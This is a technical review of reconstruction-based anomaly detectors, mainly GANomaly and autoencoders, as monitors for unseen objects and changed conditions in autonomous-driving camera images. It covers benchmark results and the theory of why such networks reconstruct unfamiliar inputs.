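Habib and colleagues call the accuracy excellent but don't count it as a success, because they used the unknown images to find the threshold, and anomaly detection is supposed to work without any prior knowledge of those images. They are right, but the separate rescaling is a bigger problem than the threshold. They had also used novel images to choose the threshold in the main test, and the detector failed anyway, so it was the rescaling that changed the result.

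### Their explanations

Habib and colleagues conclude that GANomaly succeeded on MNIST but failed on driving scenes. They found no indication that current methods of this kind could be used directly on such complex images.

The paper's main explanation is that the generator reproduced the unseen objects. In one example, the reconstruction shows a motorcycle in the bottom corner of the image as clearly as everything else, although the training images contained no motorcycles. The paper attributes this to features that the unseen classes share with the known ones. The evidence consists of example pictures, and the paper gives no reconstruction error for the street images, either overall or for the unseen objects alone. The error for the unseen objects would have been easy to calculate, since the dataset has pixel labels that outline every motorcycle. Comparing the error inside and outside those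 outlines would have shown whether the generator really copied unseen objects as well as known ones.

The authors also blame the size of the unseen objects, which cover far fewer pixels than the known classes. But if the reconstructions are as good as they believe, small size can't be an independent cause under the single-encoder rule, because a perfect copy scores zero whatever the size of the unseen object. Size matters under that rule only if the copy has errors, because a few wrong pixels then have to stand out against the rest of the image. Under the two-encoder rule, size could matter even with a perfect copy, since the two encoders may code an unseen object differently and a small object would probably change the codes less than a large one.

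Some of the labels are also unsuitable for this test. One image is labeled "train" although no train is visible, and in others the object is tiny or partly hidden. Any detector would miss such cases, so counting them as failures is unfair. But the paper doesn't report how many there are, and it would take a great many to account for 954 misses. The withheld classes are also detectable in some settings. On the closely related BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit usually scored their pixels higher than normal ones, though scoring single pixels is a different task.

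Trains can resemble buildings, and the paper shows one that does. A similar argument might apply to riders, since "person" was a known class and a rider is a person on a vehicle. The argument is less convincing for bicycles, unless the generator builds them from parts it learned elsewhere.

Finally, the scenes contain many classes, seen from different angles and in different weather and light. If this variation also makes the scores of normal images vary, a small object has to raise the score more than a change from sun to rain does to be detected. Habib and colleagues don't report repeating the experiment with only clear daytime images, which could have tested this. They also don't break down the results by class or object size, so their paper can't show which of these explanations matters most.

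### How far the result reaches

The conclusion about "current state-of-the-art methods" is broader than the evidence. Habib and colleagues tested only GANomaly, which was five years old at the time, without even a simple pixel comparison as a baseline. We can't tell whether GANomaly was unusually bad at this task or whether the objects, which were small and sometimes invisible, would have been too hard for any detector that gives a whole image one score.

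They also changed GANomaly to get the best possible reconstructions. This may have made detection harder, because the method depends on bad reconstructions of unfamiliar objects. One of the result tables is labeled "Epoch 190", which suggests that the network went through the training images 190 times. Akcay and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on MNIST and 25 on X-ray images. The paper also doesn't state the length of the latent code for street images, which matters because a longer code leaves more room for details of unfamiliar objects. The original design might have behaved differently, but not necessarily better, because blurry reconstructions raise the error on normal images too.

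The 98 novel images used to set the threshold came from the test set, which gave the detector an advantage it would not have on the road. That advantage can't explain the detector's failure, and it makes the near-chance result look slightly weaker still. The normal images used to set the threshold were the training images, which is also a problem. A network often reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold that suits the training images may produce too many false alarms on new normal images. This may partly explain why one rule flagged 442 new normal images.

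The study is good evidence that this version of GANomaly can't serve as a monitor for street scenes. The well-copied motorcycle is also a reason to doubt reconstruction-based detection in general, but other experiments have to confirm this.

### What the group did next

The study was part of SafeWahr, a publicly funded German project on monitoring the perception of autonomous vehicles, which ran from June 2021 to September 2024. TU Clausthal's *Successful Completion of the SafeWahr Project* lists the study among the project's research. According to the final report by another partner, Intel Deutschland's *SafeWahr*, the project developed three monitors. One checked whether the perception system's output met safety requirements, and another estimated how confident the system could be. The third, the "Situation Monitor", was meant to distinguish known from unknown scenarios, the task for which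 Habib and colleagues had considered GANomaly. The company Deep Safety led the work on this monitor.

The dependability cage existed for some time without such a detector. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) leaves out the quantitative monitor because VanAssist, the project behind that version of the cage, had not implemented it.

In April 2026, Aslam, Habib and colleagues renamed the quantitative monitor the "Anomaly Monitor" in *Connected Dependability Cage*. They write that it uses autoencoders and "GAN-based models like GANomaly", and cite the 2023 study for this, but they don't mention that GANomaly failed in that study.

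The definition of an anomaly is also wider than before and includes unusual behaviour by a known class, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie. When the monitor flags a scene, the car is supposed to stop relying on its neural networks and switch to a simpler system that clusters laser scanner points and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This would not work with the error rates of 2023, because the car would switch to the backup system in about half of ordinary scenes under one scoring rule and would almost never switch when an unseen object appeared under the other.

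The new test used a Volkswagen ID.3 and its front camera in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. A person lay on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged the scene, triggering an emergency stop and saving the data. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception network with the recorded scene. On the second run, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

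Aslam and colleagues conclude that the monitor "reliably identified previously unseen scenes", and they mention extensive vehicle testing in their abstract. But they describe only this one scenario for the Anomaly Monitor. They give no detection or false-alarm rate and don't say whether an autoencoder, GANomaly or something else produced the alarm. The second run repeated the situation the network had just learned, so it doesn't show that the network would recognise a different person lying on a different road. They describe the evaluation as qualitative, say they have not yet tested the automatic switch to the backup system, and plan to measure performance on public roads.

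## What have other tests of autoencoders on street images found?

GANomaly's failure on Berkeley DeepDrive could be a weakness of that one detector. Other groups have tested simpler autoencoders on street images, some to detect unseen objects and others to detect changes in weather, light or place. The autoencoders were poor at detecting objects. Their results on weather, light and place ranged from almost perfect to no better than guessing, and were best where the normal images varied least.

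### Unseen objects in the CAOS benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues compared an autoencoder with five other detectors on their Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, in which a detector scores every pixel. One half of CAOS, BDD-Anomaly, consists of real images, with motorcycles, bicycles and trains withheld from training.

The other half, StreetHazards, comes from the driving simulator CARLA. Some earlier benchmarks pasted objects into street photographs, where a detector could find them by their wrong lighting or unnatural edges. Hendrycks and colleagues instead placed three-dimensional objects in the simulated streets and rendered the whole scene again, so the lighting on the objects matched their surroundings. They used 250 object models, including kangaroos, helicopters, bathtubs and grandfather clocks. Three simulated towns supplied 5,125 training images, a fourth supplied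 1,031 validation images, and two more supplied 1,500 test images with anomalies.

The autoencoder was a four-layer U-Net (a type of encoder-decoder network) adapted from work on brain scans. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs and used each pixel's reconstruction error as its anomaly score. The other five detectors used a segmentation network. The table shows two of them, MaxLogit and an older baseline that flags pixels where the network's highest class probability is low.

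| Detector | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards FPR95 | StreetHazards AUPR | BDD-Anomaly AUROC | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 91.7% | 2.2% | 64.0% | 74.1% | 0.7% |
| Highest probability | 87.7% | 33.7% | 6.6% | 87.7% | 24.5% | 3.7% |
| MaxLogit | 89.3% | 26.5% | 10.6% | 92.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% |

The autoencoder's AUROC is above 50% on both datasets, so its errors contain some information about unseen objects. But its FPR95 on StreetHazards is 91.7%, hardly better than the 95% expected from random guessing. On BDD-Anomaly, it came last of the six detectors on all three measures.

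The autoencoder's AUPR there was 0.7%, no better than chance, since the anomalous objects fill 0.83% of the pixels and random guessing would score about 0.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless write that all methods performed substantially better than chance. The autoencoder's AUROC of 64% is compatible with its low AUPR if the pixels with the very largest errors were mostly in ordinary parts of the scene.

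### How MaxLogit works

For each pixel, a segmentation network first calculates one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into the class probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The older baseline uses the highest probability and MaxLogit the highest logit, both with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more suspicious pixel:

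highest-probability score = −max p_k

MaxLogit score = −max f_k

In an invented example, a network with 19 classes processes a pixel on a van, which resembles both a car and a truck. The logits are 10 for "car", 10 for "truck" and 0 for the other 17 classes, so the highest probability is only 50%. A second pixel, on an unknown object, has a logit of 4 for one class and −3 for the other 18. Its highest probability is 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The older baseline therefore ranks the van as more suspicious than the unknown object. MaxLogit ranks them correctly, with scores of −10 for the van and −4 for the unknown object.

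The difference matters more when a network has many similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit's AUROC was higher than the baseline's by 0.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.9 points on BDD-Anomaly. MaxLogit also produces fewer false alarms along the outlines of known objects. At the edge between a car and the road, neither class has a high probability, but the highest logit can stay nearly constant.

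MaxLogit still marks many outlines, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can avoid this problem because it has no classes. An autoencoder also needs no labels, whereas MaxLogit's segmentation network was trained on images that people had labelled pixel by pixel. These would be good reasons to prefer an autoencoder if it found the objects.

### Weaknesses of the CAOS comparison

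CAOS included only one autoencoder, and Hendrycks and colleagues put less effort into it than into the segmentation network, which had a much larger encoder and trained for 20 epochs. More training would probably have made the autoencoder copy the normal parts of the scene more accurately, but it might have done the same for the unseen objects, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have helped.

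Using a U-Net may also have hurt the results. A standard U-Net has shortcuts that carry fine detail from the encoder directly to the decoder. These are useful for segmentation, but in an autoencoder they would let details of an unfamiliar object bypass the compressed code. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether they removed the shortcuts.

The real images also test only three kinds of object. By the group's count, BDD100K contains 10,229 bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles but only 180 trains, so BDD-Anomaly probably mostly tests two-wheelers. Chan and colleagues decided not to use it after finding several labelling mistakes, including known objects labelled as trains or bicycles. They also objected that its "unknown" classes appear in Cityscapes, the dataset used to train most segmentation networks. That objection doesn't apply to the autoencoder, because Hendrycks and colleagues trained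 it without those classes.

StreetHazards has more varied objects but less realistic scenes. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 datasets in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They note that the objects in StreetHazards are often an unrealistic size or in implausible places, and that most are nowhere near the car's path. They also warn that a method that works in simulation may not work on real images.

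Wrong labels and odd placements affected every detector in the comparison, so they are unlikely to explain why the autoencoder did so much worse than MaxLogit. Its weak training might explain part of the gap. Even so, the result agrees with what Habib and colleagues found using a different model and a different kind of score.

### New weather, light and places

Reconstruction error has worked better when the whole image changes. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) built a variational autoencoder that also steers. Their data came from a Toyota Prius with a forward-facing camera. The encoder compresses each 66 by 200 pixel image to 25 latent variables. One is trained to match the curvature of a human driver's path, and the decoder uses all 25 to rebuild the image.

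The anomaly score takes into account how uncertain the reconstruction is:

1. The software draws 20 codes from the distributions that the encoder outputs, and the decoder turns each code into an image.
2. For every pixel, the software calculates the mean and the variance over the 20 images.
3. It divides the difference between the real pixel and the mean by the square root of the variance, and averages the result over all pixels.

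As a formula, this is

D(x) = average over pixels of |x − E[x̂]| / √Var[x̂]

where E[x̂] is the mean reconstruction and Var[x̂] is its variance. An error of 0.1 counts as 2 where the reconstructions typically vary by 0.05, but only as 0.5 where they vary by 0.2. Errors therefore count for less in places that the model reproduces inconsistently even when the scene is familiar.

Amini and colleagues report that the score detected over 97% of frames from a time of day missing from training, and all camera malfunctions in their data. Both changes affect most of the image. Detection rates also need to be read alongside the share of ordinary frames that the same threshold flags, because a detector that flags every frame would have a detection rate of 100%.

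Kratz (2019), in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, allows a closer look because it reports AUROC for several scores on the same images. Kratz adapted three detectors, all of which contain an autoencoder, to images of 256 by 256 pixels:

- **ALOCC** scores an image by running its reconstruction through a discriminator.
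- **GPND** (generative probabilistic novelty detection) trains an autoencoder against two discriminators, one for images and one for codes. It then estimates how probable the image is under the distribution of normal images.
- **Deep SVDD** (deep support vector data description) trains an autoencoder, discards the decoder and continues to train the encoder until it maps normal images close to a single point. The score is the distance from that point, so it involves no reconstruction.

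For each detector, Kratz also tested the plain reconstruction error of its autoencoder.

One dataset came from a simulator. The normal images showed a highway in sunshine, and the novel ones showed the same highway in fog or a city in sunshine. The other dataset, Dr(eye)ve, consists of real videos of five minutes each. Kratz took the normal images from five sunny drives on highways or country roads, and the novel ones from nine drives in rain and three sunny drives through town centres. The AUROC values were:

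| Score | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real town centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC, discriminator | 99.8% | 99.9% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| ALOCC, reconstruction error | 33.0% | 99.9% | 56.0% | 70.5% |
| GPND, probability | 95.5% | 2.1% | 42.7% | 38.5% |
| GPND, reconstruction error | 51.6% | 54.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Deep SVDD, distance | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| Deep SVDD, reconstruction error | 96.9% | 99.7% | 74.8% | 94.8% |

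With their own scores, ALOCC and Deep SVDD were reliable in the simulator, but on real images ALOCC fell to chance and Deep SVDD to about 80%. The highest value on real images, 94.8%, came from the plain reconstruction error of the autoencoder that Deep SVDD starts from. A simple autoencoder can therefore distinguish town centres from country roads, at least in this dataset.

GPND's 2.1% is far below 50%, which means that it separated the simulated city from the highway almost perfectly but rated the city as more normal. Reversing the score would fix this case but ruin the result on fog, where the original direction was right. As Kratz points out, nobody can know in advance whether the next kind of novelty will be rated as more or less normal, so such a detector isn't safe to rely on.

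Similarly, ALOCC's reconstruction error scored only 33.0% in fog, meaning that foggy images usually had smaller errors than the sunny ones the model had learned from. Fog hides detail, and an image with little detail is probably easier to reconstruct. But the autoencoder from Deep SVDD scored 96.9% on the same images with nearly the same layers, so whether fog raises or lowers the error also depends on how the autoencoder was trained.

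The results on real images are probably too favourable. Kratz took five frames per second from the five normal videos, each five minutes long, and randomly split the 7,500 frames into training, validation and test sets. The training set received 6,000 of them, so almost every normal test frame had a neighbour in it, recorded a fifth of a second earlier or later. The rainy and urban frames came from other drives, so a detector could score well by recognising the five training drives, regardless of the weather. Ruling this out would require normal test frames from a sunny country drive not used in training.

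Kratz had also considered Berkeley DeepDrive but dropped it, partly for lack of time and partly because initial tests suggested it would be harder. This is probably because, as the thesis notes, Berkeley DeepDrive has 100,000 videos with many more landscapes and camera angles, whereas Dr(eye)ve has 74 videos and the simulated images come from a single drive.

Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues ran such a test on Berkeley DeepDrive in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*. They trained a convolutional autoencoder for 250 epochs on 11,000 daytime images taken in clear weather, so short training, as in CAOS, can't explain the results here. They tested it on 1,453 other clear daytime images; 24,273 daytime images with clouds, rain, fog or snow; 27,970 night images; and images from KITTI, a dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany.

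The autoencoder struggled to tell these groups apart because the distributions of its reconstruction errors largely overlapped. The errors differed only marginally between day and night, though a person or a program that measured only average brightness could easily separate the two.

Ranjbar and colleagues' method separated the groups well without reconstruction. They trained a network to tell each training image from all the others, which places similar images close together in a space of 256 features. A new image's score is its distance from the training images in that space, adjusted for how widely the training images spread in each direction. Night images were farthest away. The KITTI images, mostly taken on clear days, were closer than the American images taken in bad weather. The images therefore contained the information needed to recognise the change, but reconstruction error did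 not capture it well.

### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether reconstruction error can predict when a car is about to fail, which may matter more to a developer than whether an image is unfamiliar. Their monitor, SelfOracle, runs alongside a neural network that has learned to steer by imitating a human driver. It receives the same camera images as the network but has no access to the network.

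SelfOracle sets its threshold without any examples of anomalies. After training the autoencoder on normal driving, Stocco and colleagues calculated its errors on the training images and fitted a gamma distribution to them, a curve suited to positive numbers with a long upper tail. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the value that the fitted distribution exceeds with that probability:

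θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F is the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that an error is no larger than a given value. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of the most recent frames so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

The experiment used the simulator of the online school Udacity, with three steering networks and three tracks. Each network drove each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was the same as in training. The others added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined that cycle with one kind of weather. The networks could drive several laps in normal conditions without an accident, but they sometimes hit something or left the road when conditions changed. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the accident.

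Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of the accidents overall, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. For NVIDIA's DAVE-2, one of the steering networks, the results depended heavily on the threshold. With ε at 5%, the variational autoencoder predicted 149 of 196 accidents (76%) and raised false alarms in 4.2% of normal windows. With ε at 1%, it predicted 107 (55%), and false alarms fell to 0.3%.

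The type of autoencoder also mattered. A convolutional autoencoder caught 6 of the 196 accidents at the looser threshold and none at the stricter one, although its AUROC was 82%. Its reconstruction errors tended to be larger before accidents, but they seldom exceeded the upper range of normal errors. A monitor in a car has to use a fixed threshold, so an AUROC of 82% would not have helped.

SelfOracle gives the best evidence that reconstruction error can be useful to a vehicle, because it predicted the outcome that matters instead of a label such as "rain". The test was easy in one respect, because the autoencoder had trained on laps of the same three tracks. The road, trees and bridges were familiar, so nearly everything unfamiliar came from the light and weather. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to repeating a known track in known weather, and is weak evidence of the rate on a new road.

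*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a later study that used SelfOracle for comparison, identifies a more basic limitation. Its main criticism is that SelfOracle uses no information about the internal workings of the steering network. The two are connected only by having learned from the same images. SelfOracle may therefore raise an alarm in rain that the steering network handles well, and it will probably miss a steering failure on an image that is easy to reconstruct. The design of Amini and colleagues connects steering and reconstruction more closely, since the steering command and the reconstruction come from the same encoder.

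### Weather as a source of false alarms

Rain, fog and darkness change most of the pixels in an image, so even small errors can add up to a clear signal, whereas an unseen object changes only part of the image. None of these experiments shows an autoencoder reliably finding such objects in street scenes, and the sensitivity that helps it detect bad weather makes finding them harder.

The SelfOracle results can be used to estimate how large this problem is. In changed light or weather, with DAVE-2 steering and ε at 5%, the variational autoencoder raised 149 correct alarms and 304 false ones (alarms that no accident followed) in 2,470 windows. Stocco and colleagues had added darkness, rain, snow and fog to these scenes, but no unfamiliar objects. If SelfOracle had been meant to detect unfamiliar objects, all 453 alarms would have been false, which is 18% of the windows, compared with 4.2% in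 normal conditions. The true share would probably be higher, because the group didn't count false alarms that directly followed an earlier one.

If a developer raised the threshold until rain no longer triggered the detector, the detector would also miss every object that raises the score less than rain does. Scoring single pixels avoids mixing the object with the rest of the image, but rain can still raise the error of ordinary pixels all over the scene.

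Other detectors have trouble with changed conditions too. Chan and colleagues grouped the images in their road-obstacle dataset by surface and weather, and none of the detectors they tested performed consistently across the groups. Cracks, leaves, gravel and wet surfaces could all cause false alarms. One of the strongest detectors was a segmentation network retrained to give uncertain predictions for objects from another dataset. Its AUPR was 98.6% on gravel, 43.2% on wet roads that reflected the sun and 30.5% in snowstorms. Differences in the size of the obstacles may explain part of this drop, because AUPR depends on how common anomalous pixels are.

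Still, training with labels can make a segmentation network less sensitive to weather. If its training images include wet and dry roads, both labelled "road", it gets a lower loss by ignoring the difference. An autoencoder has no information about which differences matter to a driver, and its loss is lower when its copy of a wet road looks wet.

The obvious remedy is to train the autoencoder on every kind of weather, so that it treats rain and darkness as normal. This should reduce the false alarms, but the model must also be able to reproduce a much wider range of images. Habib and colleagues trained GANomaly on street scenes in varied weather and light, and it also reproduced a motorcycle.

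## Why can these models reproduce objects they have never seen?

GANomaly's losses were computed only on normal images, so training never penalised it for reconstructing a motorcycle well. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a network that returned every input unchanged would have a perfect training loss but detect no anomalies.

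The error on unfamiliar images is therefore a side effect of other choices, such as code length, layer type and training time. It is sometimes large enough to be useful, as with many digits, but it can also disappear.

### Zero error far from the data

The clearest case is the linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) builds on results from the 1980s to show that such a network can perfectly reproduce points that are nothing like its training data.

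Suppose the data are centred on zero and the code holds d numbers. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the d directions in which the normal data vary most and discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the reconstruction is

x̂ = x V Vᵀ

Now take any point a that is a combination of these directions, a = c Vᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

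â = a V Vᵀ = c (VᵀV) Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The error is exactly zero. The numbers in c can be arbitrarily large, so a can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

Suppose all normal points in a two-dimensional space lie on the diagonal between (−5, −5) and (5, 5), and the autoencoder compresses each point to a single number. The autoencoder learns the whole diagonal line, including the parts with no data, so it reproduces (1000, 1000) without error. The point (3, 4), which is close to normal data, comes back as (3.5, 3.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The detector therefore ranks (3, 4) as more anomalous than (1000, 1000), because it measures distance from the line rather than from the data.

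### Nonlinear networks and artificial digits

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far from the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one there. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on points in a plane and found areas of very low reconstruction error well outside the data. When the data formed two clusters, the error was also very low in an area between them. Using sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, avoided most of the low-error areas outside the data but not the one between clusters.

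They then trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. To look for blind spots, they:

1. chose points across the two-dimensional space of codes;
2. used the decoder to turn each point into an artificial image;
3. passed that image through the whole autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

One artificial image shared features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47, so any threshold low enough to flag the artificial image would also flag every normal image. A second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed normal image.

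These gaps are so large partly because the decoder itself made the artificial images, so they contain only what it can draw. Real handwriting has details that two numbers can't encode. The experiment proves that blind spots exist, but not that real objects often fall into them. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on real images of the other digits. Its AUROC was 86.6%, so most unfamiliar digits had larger errors than most normal ones.

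Bouman and Heskes also report that whether the failure occurs depends on the digits chosen as normal and on the random seed that sets the network's initial weights. In some runs, a low-error region vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One region at the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept.

This irregularity is a problem for developers, who have no anomalies to test with and so can't tell a good run from a bad one. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for artificial images with low errors before using a detector. They suggest an optimisation algorithm for larger codes, where a grid search is impossible. Finding no such images would not prove that the detector is safe.

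### Join blindness

Yamaç and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a network's range, the set of all outputs it can produce. In their simplest model, each normal class fills a line or plane through the origin. The "union" of these classes contains only the points that belong to some class, while the "join" also contains every sum of points from different classes. A network whose range grows from the union to the join will accept mixtures of normal classes, a failure they call "join blindness".

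Suppose an image consists of three numbers, and there are two normal classes, one along the x-axis and the other along the y-axis. The union of the classes is the two axes, and their join is the entire x–y plane. The table shows the error for three points, assuming the network always returns the nearest point in its range.

| Point | Status | Range is the plane | Range is the two axes | Range is the x-axis |
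|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | Normal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 3, 0) | Unfamiliar | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 2) | Unfamiliar | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the network has learned the plane, it flags (0, 0, 2) because that point lies in a new direction. It doesn't flag (3, 3, 0), although no normal example looks like that. A linear network can't avoid this, because if it reproduces (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), it must also reproduce their sum.

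A nonlinear network can learn only the two axes. In a similar experiment with synthetic data, a linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 45.6% and a ReLU autoencoder had 100%. But the training loss is zero whether the network learns the whole plane or only the two axes, so minimising the loss does not favour the better solution.

The digits offer some evidence that this happens with images. Yamaç and colleagues trained a two-stage detector on 4, 5 and 7 and set its thresholds so that about 5% of normal digits caused an alarm. The difference between an image and its reconstruction flagged 87.6% of the 8s but only 12.3% of the 1s. They infer that an 8 needs strokes outside the learned range, while a 1 can be formed by mixing 4, 5 and 7. A simpler possibility is that a 1 has few strokes, so there is little to reconstruct incorrectly.

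### Too little capacity

Shrinking the code until the network can no longer represent anything unfamiliar can also stop it from representing normal inputs. In the last column of the table, the network can represent only the x-axis, so the normal point (0, 3, 0) has an error of 3, while the unfamiliar point (0, 0, 2) has an error of 2. Any threshold low enough to flag the unfamiliar point would also flag the normal one.

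Cai and colleagues measured both effects on medical images by changing only the length of the code. The table shows the AUROC for two collections of chest X-rays and one of brain scans.

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans with tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% |
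| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% |

A code of four numbers worked best for the X-rays, but the same length lowered the results on brain scans by more than 16 percentage points. Cai and colleagues explain this with information theory. They argue that the code should hold exactly as much information as the normal images contain, so more complex images need a longer code. A developer who has no anomalies to test on can't compare code lengths this way, and even with the best length, the X-ray results were far from reliable.

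### Why many normal classes should make it worse

Both failures probably get worse as normal data become more varied. More classes allow more mixtures, so the join contains more points that belong to no class. They also make compression harder. Yamaç and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder under simplifying assumptions, including that all classes are equally common. Let σ_W² be the variance along a direction that all M classes share, and σ_C² the variance along a direction that only one class uses. Over the whole dataset, the second variance shrinks to σ_C²/M, because only one image in M varies along that direction. The autoencoder keeps the directions with the largest variance, so it gives priority to shared ones when

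σ_W² > σ_C² / M

If the shared variance is 1 and the class-specific variance is 4, dividing the latter by the number of classes gives 4/2 = 2 for a dataset with two classes. This is larger than the shared variance, so the autoencoder keeps the class-specific directions first. With ten classes the result is 0.4, so the autoencoder drops those directions first and loses what distinguishes one normal class from another. A developer can restore this information by lengthening the code, but a longer code makes it easier to represent unfamiliar objects.

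The best experimental support comes from factory images. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) compared separate networks for each of 15 categories of products and materials, such as bottles, screws and carpet, with one network for all 15. The combined network had a smaller reconstruction error but was much worse at finding defects. As training continued, its error kept falling but its detection performance peaked and then dropped, while the separate networks kept improving.

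The AUROC of CutPaste, which learns from artificial defects and doesn't reconstruct images, also fell, from 96.1% with separate models to 77.5% with a combined one. The AUROC of DRAEM, which does reconstruct images, fell less, from 98.0% to 88.1%. Since CutPaste lost more without reconstructing anything, the whole loss can't be due to models reconstructing defects too well.

Performance also depends on which classes are normal, not just how many. In the digit experiments of Yamaç and colleagues, a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 89.3% with three normal digits, 82.9% with four, 91.0% with five and 70.4% with seven. The set of five included the digit 1, which is particularly hard to detect as an anomaly, so the detector didn't have to flag it in that test.

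None of these experiments used street scenes, so applying this to them is an inference. It seems reasonable, and street scenes may even be harder than the theory suggests. A mixture of a 4 and a 7 is an anomaly on MNIST, but a normal street image contains cars, trees and people together, in arrangements the network has never encountered. The network must therefore combine familiar parts in new ways just to reproduce normal images, and it may reproduce an unfamiliar motorcycle the same way. Training the same autoencoder on street scenes with more and more classes, and measuring the reconstruction error on one withheld class, would test this.

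### Does the network simply copy its input?

You et al. blame an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to pass any input through. In a single layer, y = xw + b, setting w to the identity matrix and b to zero gives zero loss on normal data but also copies every anomaly. They argue that copying becomes easier than learning what normal data looks like when that data spans 15 different categories. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still calls the shortcut a fundamental challenge for reconstruction methods, and lists GANomaly as one of these methods.

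Cai and colleagues reply that a short code prevents an autoencoder from copying every input. They prove that the linear layers around the code can't do so if the code has fewer than D/2 numbers, where D is how many the layer before it has. In fact, fewer than D is enough, because linear layers can't preserve D independent numbers in a code with fewer than D. Bouman and Heskes's digit experiments support the reply, since their autoencoders reproduced artificial anomalies even with two-number codes. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) also describes an autoencoder that reproduces outliers without copying every input.

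The two sides are partly talking about different networks. You et al. analysed layers without a narrow code, to which the proof doesn't apply. The proof also rules out only exact copying of every possible input, while a detector fails if it copies most photographs well. One of the autoencoders that Yamaç et al. trained on high-quality photographs came close to this. Its typical error was about a fifth of one brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and almost as small for heavily blurred photographs. Its AUROC averaged 50.4% over 16 tests with blur, rain and other defects.

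It is unclear whether GANomaly was copying street images in this way, partly because its code length for those images is unknown. Testing it on random noise would help show whether it was. A network that copies its input should reproduce noise about as well as a street, while one that assembles images from familiar parts should be able to reproduce a motorcycle but not noise.

### Shared parts

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, suggest that an autoencoder can reproduce an anomaly if it shares local patterns, such as edges, with the normal images, or if the decoder is powerful enough to decode an unusual code well. This explanation doesn't require the network to copy its input, and it fits the motorcycle well. Cars also have tyres, lamps, glass and painted metal, so a network that has learned to reproduce these may need little else to reproduce a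 motorcycle.

Shared parts and join blindness are nearly the same explanation at different levels of detail. Gong and colleagues describe what an anomaly shares with normal images, and Yamaç and colleagues describe the resulting set of images the network can produce. Neither group measured which parts of an unseen street object a network reproduces. Even a badly reproduced part may not help detection, because averaging over a large image can hide a small error.

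### Simple images and high likelihoods

A related problem is that generative models that estimate probabilities can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, whose images show animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a much higher likelihood, at 2.39 bits per image value compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN models behaved the same way. The study left out GANs because there was no established way to calculate their likelihoods.

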